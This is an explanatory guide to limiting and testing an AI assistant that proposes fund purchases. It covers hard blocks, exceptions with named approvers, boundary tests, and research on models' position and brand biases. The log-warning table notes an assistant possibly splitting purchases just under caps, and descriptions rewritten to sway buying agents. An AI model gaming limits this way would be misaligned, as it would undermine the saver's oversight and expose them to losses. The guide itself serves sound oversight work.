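The trader noticed the mistake and canceled the orders 14 minutes after sending them. By then an index of European shares had fallen by about 4%, and the error cost Citigroup $48 million. It could have cost far more, but the software was spreading the sales over the whole day. The regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

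The hard blocks applied to each stock separately, with limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares. The 291 orders that got past them averaged about $670 million. London had no hard block on the total value of the basket, only a soft warning at $100 million. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. Because of the missing prices, London's warning read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" is the basket's total value), and it was at the bottom of the list.

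The firm added a $4 billion limit in London 11 days after the error. That limit would have stopped this basket, but it is still 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so it would have allowed an order with one extra zero and blocked one with two. The firm also cut the limit on each share's order from $2 billion to $250 million.

The case shows soft warnings at their worst, but it isn't evidence of how often they work, because regulators don't publish notices about errors that traders catch in time.

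### An exception procedure

As Powers and colleagues use the term, a hard stop can be lifted, but only by someone other than the person at the screen. The saver can therefore keep a hard stop and still allow exceptions, provided that each one has a named approver, a recorded reason, an amount and an expiry date.

The approver should not be the person who wants the purchase. Citigroup's trader cleared the warnings on their own order, and nobody was checking whether such overrides were appropriate. The firm's internal auditors had reported this gap in August 2020, according to the PRA. In a separate system that quotes prices to clients, traders changed a size limit about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed. Software should enforce the approval requirement so that it doesn't depend on people knowing the policy.

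The reason given for an override should contain a fact that someone could check later. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020) found 177 different reasons on the menus of ten health care sites, but three categories covered 78% of overrides: that the doctor would monitor the patient or take precautions, that the interaction wasn't clinically significant, and that the benefit outweighed the risk. Like the assistant's arguments, these reasons could be given in almost any case. A reason such as "no approved fund holds inflation-linked bonds" would be false for most requests, so a later reader learns something from it. If the reason includes a promise to do something later, such as a review in three months, the record needs a date for it, because selecting a promise from a menu doesn't ensure that anyone keeps it.

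The approver should type the amount instead of clicking "OK". *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes software for children's prescriptions that makes a doctor retype any dose outside the permitted range. Its designers preferred this to requiring a reason, because a doctor can have a good reason for an unusual dose and still mistype it. Retyping only helps if the person has to enter the right kind of figure. Citigroup's trader would have typed 58 million again. If the software had required the total in dollars and compared it with its own figure, the two would have differed by a factor of more than 7,000.

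The expiry date is meant to stop an exception from staying in force after the reason for it has passed. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 5% from the level at which the order was placed. Staff raised this to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and nobody reviewed it until after the error more than two years later. The FCA found that the old setting would have suspended more of the orders.

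An approver who is short of time also needs a way to postpone the decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes an alert about blood pressure treatment that gave doctors separate options to override it or see it again at the next visit. If the saver postpones the decision, the block should stay in place.

In the gate, an exception changes one condition:

```
fund passes if
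    it is on the list and its approval is current
    or an unused, unexpired exception names this fund
       and order.amount <= exception.amount
```

The other clauses still apply. The gate should mark the exception as used in the same locked step that reserves the money, or two simultaneous proposals could both rely on it. The assistant must not have write access to the exceptions file.

### One exception for the inflation fund

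The saver has spent $12,000 when the gate blocks the $4,000 proposal for the inflation-linked fund. The fund is not on the list because it has nine years of published prices and the saver's test requires ten. It passes the other tests.

The assistant made the request, so the saver could formally approve it. But the saver has now read the case for the fund and wants it, so they ask their sister, whom they named as approver when they wrote the rules. She spends 20 minutes on the fund's official documents and finds that many of its bonds won't be repaid for 20 years or more, so its price could fall sharply if interest rates rise. The assistant's paragraph hadn't mentioned this. She approves half the amount. A saver with nobody to ask could make themselves wait a week, which is a weaker check but better than deciding immediately.

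| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Clause waived | The list of 60 funds |
| Applies to | This fund's identifier, for one purchase |
| Approver | The saver's sister |
| Reason | No approved fund holds inflation-linked bonds; this one is a year short of the ten-year test |
| Evidence | The fund's official documents, with the date she read them |
| Amount | At most $2,000 |
| Expires | After 14 days |

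The assistant proposes the fund again at $2,000. The gate finds the exception, runs its other checks as usual and sends the alert, which counts as one of the two allowed that week. If the saver buys, the total rises to $14,000. When the assistant suggests another $2,000 of the same fund a few days later, the gate blocks it because the exception is used up.

This exception changes where $2,000 of the saver's money goes but doesn't increase the most they can lose, because the purchase still counts toward the $20,000 total. An exception to the total would increase that possible loss, and an attractive fund doesn't change how much the saver can bear to lose. If their finances change, they should revise the rule when no purchase is waiting.

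### What the approver should read

Had the saver's sister read only the assistant's paragraph, she would probably have approved the full $4,000. People can find arguments for wrong answers persuasive, as the earlier experiments showed, but the argument would be weak evidence even for a reader whom nobody could sway. Evidence changes the odds that a proposal is good by the ratio

P(evidence | good proposal) / P(evidence | bad proposal)

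Suppose one in five funds requested as exceptions is good, and the assistant can write a convincing case for 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. A good fund is then 1.06 times as likely as a bad one to get a convincing case, so reading such a case raises the chance that the fund is good from 20% to 21%. Now suppose that 90% of good funds and 20% of bad ones pass a check of their official documents. A good fund is then 4.5 times as likely as a bad one to pass, and a fund that passes has a 53% chance of being good.

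A fund's documents help because they don't depend on the assistant. Citigroup's trader checked the basket's value, but the field only repeated the number the trader had just typed. An approver who reads the assistant's summary of the documents has the same problem. She should find the documents herself, without following the assistant's links, and then read the assistant's argument as a list of claims to check.

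### When the same exception keeps coming back

Several exceptions for the same reason suggest that the rule leaves out a fact that matters, whereas a single exception shows only that one case was unusual. The alert about anti-inflammatory painkillers is an example. Going by its figures, doctors overrode it in 60% of cases where the patient had taken such a drug before, but in only 37 of 949 cases (4%) where the patient hadn't. Doctors presumably reasoned that someone who had tolerated the drug once would do so again. They may have been wrong, since harm from these drugs can build up. Either way, the hospital would learn more from reviewing the cases where patients had taken such a drug before than from urging doctors to take the alert more seriously.

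Sometimes the rule itself is faulty. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, traced irrelevant warnings about duplicate drugs and interactions to medicines that patients no longer took, and mainly recommended revising the rules behind the alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) lists an alert that went off when physicians started checking a patient's medicines before the pharmacists had done their part. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026) found that how often staff overrode warnings varied widely even among hospitals that used the pumps' built-in drug limits about equally often. The researchers suspect this is because the hospitals had set the limits differently.

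A rule can be wrong even when nobody overrides it. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a review of 69 studies, found that almost all the alerts improved prescribing. But surgical-site infections rose at one hospital after it introduced an alert to shorten antibiotic treatment around heart surgery.

The saver can sort the exceptions by clause and reason every few months. If each exception takes two people a combined 40 minutes and rewriting a clause takes two hours, the rewrite makes up its time once it has avoided three exceptions. The saver would have good reason to lower the ten-year test to nine if four approved funds had each missed it by a year or less, but not if the four exceptions had nothing in common. If the sister has approved every request, the rule may be too strict, or she may have stopped reading the documents, so the saver should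 ask her about the last fund before changing anything.

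## Testing whether the limits do their job

Three kinds of failure each need their own test. A bug could let an order for $4,500 through the saver's gate. Code without bugs could still block a fund the saver would happily own. Even if the code is sound and the clauses are well chosen, the assistant could propose one of the weakest of the 60 funds every week.

### Does the code apply the clause?

If a programmer writes "less than" instead of "at most", the result changes only for an order of exactly $4,000. Tests with ordinary amounts would miss this mistake, so the saver should try values just below, at and just above each threshold.

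| What the test varies | Values | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount, with nothing committed | $3,999.99, $4,000.00, $4,000.01 | Pass, pass, block |
| Amount, with $17,000 committed | $2,999.99, $3,000.00, $3,000.01 | Pass, pass, block |
| Alerts in the previous seven days | 1, 2, 3 | Pass, block, block |
| The fund's fee | 0.49%, 0.50%, 0.51% | Pass, pass, block |
| Fee, price or running total | Blank | Block, and log "could not check" |
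| Two simultaneous orders, with $16,000 committed | $4,000 each | One pass, one block |

Each test should stay well inside every limit except the one it is testing, or the wrong clause may block the order. If the second test used $16,000 and an order for $4,000.01, the cap on single purchases would block the order even if the code never checked the total.

Timing faults may appear only once in many attempts. The tester can expose them by adding a one-second pause between reading the total and reserving the money. Without a working lock, both orders will then pass nearly every time.

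Writing the tests can also reveal an ambiguity in the clause, such as whether an alert sent exactly seven days ago still counts. Either answer is fine as long as the code and the test use the same one.

The saver can check the tests by breaking the gate on purpose, for example by changing "at most" to "less than" in one clause, and running the tests again. If they all still pass, a test is missing. Once the gate is in use, the saver can submit a forbidden proposal every month, such as $40,000 of an unlisted stock, to check that the gate is still running.

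### Does the clause match what the saver meant?

Yu and colleagues replayed old conversations and found that their rule about overdue bills was backward. The saver can test the clauses in the same way, using proposals instead of conversations. The 40 old alerts can't provide this test, because the saver wrote the clauses to fit them. Instead, the assistant can generate 300 new proposals under the old loose instruction, using market data from 300 past dates, and submit them to a copy of the gate that sends nothing.

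If the copy treated the proposals as one continuous run, the first few purchases would use up the total, and the copy would correctly block everything after them. So each proposal needs its own realistic starting total and alert count.

For every proposal, the saver then judges only whether the assistant should have been allowed to suggest that purchase. The saver does not see the gate's result, which might sway them, or the fund's later price.

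A second judge, such as the saver's sister, shows how far two people agree on what the rules should do. Agreement can be moderate even on narrower questions. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), people labeled whether search results met particular requirements, and their agreement was 0.67 to 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The saver and their sister should settle their disagreements before they look at the gate's verdicts.

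If the true rate of mismatches between judges and gate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If there are no mismatches in 300 cases, the mismatch rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. With only 40 cases, the same result would put the rate below about 7%. Six mismatches in 300 cases give an estimated rate of 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%.

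A perfect score on a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. *BiasMix-Finance* (Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) had three models divide money among 16 funds for cautious, moderate and aggressive investors, with caps on risk, fees and concentration. Depending on the model and the prompting method, 48% to 86% of first drafts broke at least one cap. Code then replaced each faulty draft with the nearest portfolio that met every cap, and no final portfolio broke one. But each combination of model and prompting method had only 21 test cases, so a perfect score shows only that the success rate is probably above 84.5%. The nine combinations give 189 results, but they reuse the same 21 cases, so they are weaker evidence than results from 189 separate cases. The code's design is better evidence that the caps hold, since it searches only among portfolios that meet them.

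The saver's 300 proposals could have the same weakness if most of them concern a few funds. They could also be too easy. If 200 are for single companies' shares, the gate will get those right and the overall rate will look good. The saver should test extra proposals close to the limits and report those results separately.

### Breaches, false blocks and lost value

Suppose the 300 cases produce these invented results:

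| Judges' verdict | Gate passed | Gate blocked | Average yearly gain lost per block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Should pass | 96 | 4 | $30 |
| Should block | 2 | 198 | None |

A breach here is a proposal that the gate passed and the judges would have blocked, even if it met every written clause. The *breach rate* is the share of unwanted proposals that passed:

2 / (2 + 198) = 1%

The *false-block rate* is the share of wanted proposals that the gate blocked:

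4 / (96 + 4) = 4%

The *value lost to the limits* is what the falsely blocked proposals were expected to gain, minus what the saver's next choice would gain:

4 × $30 = $120 a year

This comes to 40 cents for each proposal tested, assuming the saver would have acted on all four. The estimates should use only what the saver could have known on the day.

The gate disagreed with the judges in six cases, or 2%, but that figure combines breaches with false blocks. Both rates should be reported separately, because a gate that blocked everything would have a breach rate of zero and a false-block rate of 100%. The separate rates are less certain than the combined one because each is based on fewer cases. With four false blocks among 100 wanted proposals, the 95% interval for the false-block rate runs from about 1% to 10%.

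Some limits change a proposal instead of blocking it. For these, Kukreja and colleagues measure the distance between the draft portfolio *w* and the corrected one *w\**:

D = √Σ(w\*ᵢ − wᵢ)²

The median distance was 0.066, equivalent to moving about 4.7% of the portfolio from one fund to another. For cautious investors, every first draft broke a cap, and typical corrections were equivalent to moving 16% to 33%. Corrections that large mean the caps determine much of the portfolio. This could be because the model ignores the investor's situation or because the caps leave it very little room. Kukreja and colleagues deliberately made the cautious caps extremely tight. The code can calculate the distance without any judges, but the distance doesn't show whether the corrected portfolio is better.

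### Reordering the options

The gate leaves the choice among the 60 funds to the assistant, so the saver also has to test how it chooses. The order in which it reads the funds shouldn't matter. Song and colleagues test this by rotating the list. With ten items, they run the same request ten times and shift the list by one place each time, so that every item appears once in every position. If the assistant picks the same fund in all ten runs, position made no difference, but if it always picks the fund in the same position, so that each fund is picked once, it chose by position alone.

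Averages can hide a model's bias toward the first option listed. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, point out that when testers show two products in both orders, a model that always picks the first one listed chooses each product 50% of the time, just as an indifferent model would. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, picked the first product in about 97% of their trials. *PriceBench* gave 28 models 3,600 hotel choices, each in two orders. Five of the models, none with more than 8 billion parameters, chose the earlier-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time.

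Larger models also respond to position. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when the product was in the bottom right corner of a web page and about five times as often when it was near the middle of the top row. When the agents read a plain text list instead, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favored the first position and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the third. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the effect.

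Later evidence is more encouraging. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at different levels of reasoning effort. Position affected the final choice mainly at lower effort, so the saver should run the test at the setting they use and repeat it if they lower the effort. The agents were also less likely to open listings further down the page, though this effect was smaller than in human shoppers. They showed signs of overlooking the middle of the list most.

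The order in which offers arrive can matter more than their position on a list. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, list position had fairly modest effects, but the agents had a strong tendency to take the first offer they received. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it every time in some conditions. If the saver's assistant receives reports on funds one at a time, the test should also shuffle the order in which they arrive.

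### Hiding the brand names

To test for brand preferences, the saver can replace the funds' names with labels such as "Fund 17" and see whether the picks change.

They may change a lot when the funds are otherwise alike. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models sets of ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a well-known brand and nine from invented ones. The well-known brand won all 670 trials. But in head-to-head choices, an unknown brand needed a rating less than a tenth of a star higher to win half the time. In a larger experiment, ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in rankings, and brand explained only 1.2%.

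Brand therefore acted mostly as a tiebreaker. But a pre-screened set can contain many near-ties, so a brand preference that rarely matters across the whole market could determine many of the choices made from that set.

In real searches, a model's preference for certain websites can also outweigh the quality of what those sites offer. Song and colleagues had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers, then compared pairs of results in which one item met one more requirement than the other. Among cases where the model chose exactly one of the two, it chose the worse item a median of 68% of the time when that item came from a site it preferred and the better one came from a site it avoided. The figure was 2% with the sites reversed and 19% when the model had no clear preference between them.

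Missing information may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Chu and Hou gave the models complete specifications, while search results often leave out something the user asked about. Song and colleagues tested this with products whose listings omitted the price. Adding the same suitable price to both listings reduced the preferred site's advantage in all five models, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Telling the models in the prompt that the site was unrelated to the price had almost no effect. The saver should therefore give the assistant every fund's fee, size and holdings instead of relying on an instruction to ignore names.

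If the picks change when the names are hidden, the preference may still be rational, since a fund company's reputation can carry real information. The saver can still find out what the preference costs. Buecheler and colleagues add a sales claim to one of two matched products and raise that product's price until the model chooses it only half the time. For GPT-4o, a claim that headphones were a best-seller with over 10,000 customers offset a price about 13% higher, or $17 on a $130 pair. With the claim "Only a few left in stock", the model chose the product 95% of the time at equal prices, but the claim offset a price only 1.6% higher, so counting choices alone would have badly overstated its strength.

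The same method works for fund names. The saver can make two copies of a fund's record that differ only in the name, list each copy first equally often, and raise the fee on the one with the famous name until the assistant picks each copy half the time. If that takes an extra 0.2 percentage points, the name could cost the saver up to $40 a year on $20,000.

These tests need repeating whenever the model changes. On identical tasks in *PriceBench*, GPT-5.4 booked hotels at an average of $247 a night and the small model Phi-4 Mini at $393. Even within one model family, the amount a model would pay for one more point of review score ranged from $107 for GPT-5.4 to $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. A saver who switched to a cheaper version of the same model could get quite different picks even if their limits stayed the same.

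### Permitted funds that the assistant never proposes

The saver can also count how often each of the 60 funds appears in test proposals. If the assistant chose at random, 100 proposals would leave out about 11 funds on average, and 300 would leave out fewer than one. But a competent assistant doesn't choose at random, so a fund may be missing because others are better. To check, the saver can improve a missing fund's record in the test, for instance by cutting its fee to zero. If the assistant still never proposes it, the fee probably isn't the reason.

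One possible reason is fame. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) found that language models analyzing investments leaned toward large companies, probably because the training data contained more about those companies. Asking a model from another provider may not help. A survey by the newsletter Latent Space found that all the leading models surveyed had the same dominant choice in 28 of 161 product categories.

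Park (2026), of the Bank for International Settlements, argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, narrows the range of recommendations a model can give. Park also argues that customers can't widen that range with better prompts. The experiment used 20 business decisions, each with a cautious option and one that favored the company's finances or competitive position. In one, a food producer finds contamination that is legal but rising, and can either halt production or continue and monitor it. Each model answered 50 times without pressure and 50 times each under pressure from shareholders, from a crisis and from competitors.

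The table covers only the decisions in which a model initially favored caution.

| Model | Cautious answers, no pressure | Cautious answers, under pressure | Cases where the majority switched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B before post-training | 58% | 43% | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after post-training | 92% | 82% | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 74% | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 98% | 1 of 60 |

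The two versions of Llama provide the best evidence, because they have the same architecture and differ in their post-training. But Park's main measure, whether the majority switched, depends heavily on where a model starts. If it gives the cautious answer with probability *p*, Park's formula for the smallest shift that reaches an even split simplifies to

−½ ln[4p(1 − p)]

This is 0.51 at 90% and 1.61 at 99%. The raw Llama started at 58%, so a 15-point fall was enough to cause many switches. GPT-5 mini fell 26 points but switched less often. The results are therefore better evidence that post-training creates strong defaults than that a model can't switch. Park also deliberately kept the prompts simple, so better ones might still work. Many customers would also want a model to keep recommending the halt in food production during a financial crisis.

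The saver may have fewer real options than the approved list suggests. If the model's training makes it avoid gold funds, approving five of them adds nothing. The saver can test for this by stating a need that only one type of fund meets. For example, "I need this money in two years" should shift the proposals toward short-term bonds. If reasonable changes to the request never change the picks, the saver will need to switch models or choose that type of fund themselves.

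### Warning signs in the logs

Between tests, the gate's log can show where to look. None of these patterns proves that something is wrong.

| Pattern | What it suggests | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposals bunched just under a cap | The assistant treats the cap as a target or splits larger purchases | The right amounts happen to be close to the cap | Lower the cap to $3,700 in a test and see whether the bunch moves; add up orders for the same fund |
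| Rising exceptions | The clause no longer fits, or the approver has stopped checking | The assistant made more proposals, or one fund merger caused several requests | Divide exceptions by blocked proposals and group them by reason |
| A list that nobody has reviewed | Some approvals rest on old facts | Someone reviewed the funds but didn't record it, or nothing has changed | Recheck five funds chosen at random |
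| Attributes that changed shortly before approval | Someone adjusted a record or offered a temporary discount to pass a test | The fund permanently cut its fee, or the data provider corrected an error | Compare the record with the fund's official documents and check again after three months |

The last pattern can involve text as well as numbers. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a second AI rewrote a product's description once, after being told not to invent features. This raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised the product's share by 23.6 points. The log should therefore keep old versions of any description the assistant reads, so that the saver can check whether a fund rose in the ranking because its facts changed or because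 its description did.

### When to tighten, loosen or withdraw a limit

The saver should decide in advance what results would make them change a rule, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterward.

A single breach justifies tightening a limit if it reveals a gap that could allow a large loss, such as a second assistant with its own $20,000 counter. Tightening a limit because of minor breaches requires more evidence. If the saver can tolerate a breach rate of 1%, two breaches in the 200 unwanted proposals don't justify a tighter limit, because the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, which includes 1%.

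A limit may need loosening if its false blocks share a cause and cost more than its correct blocks prevent. In the invented results, the limits as a whole are worth keeping if the average correct block prevents more than

$120 / 198 = $0.61 a year

in expected losses. The saver should repeat this calculation for each clause, because one bad clause can hide among good ones. A single false block is weak evidence. At a false-block rate of 4%, a batch of 25 wanted proposals will contain at least one about 64% of the time. Before adopting a looser threshold, the saver should also test it on proposals they didn't use to choose it.

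The saver can withdraw a clause if its original reason has gone, if nobody can supply the fact it depends on, or if other clauses block everything it blocks. Rarely blocking anything isn't reason enough to withdraw a clause, because the $20,000 total might not block a proposal for years and would still limit the worst possible loss. To find redundant clauses, the saver can switch off one at a time and replay the same proposals. After removing a clause, they have to replay the proposals again before removing another, because two clauses that block the same proposals will each look unnecessary while the other is in place.
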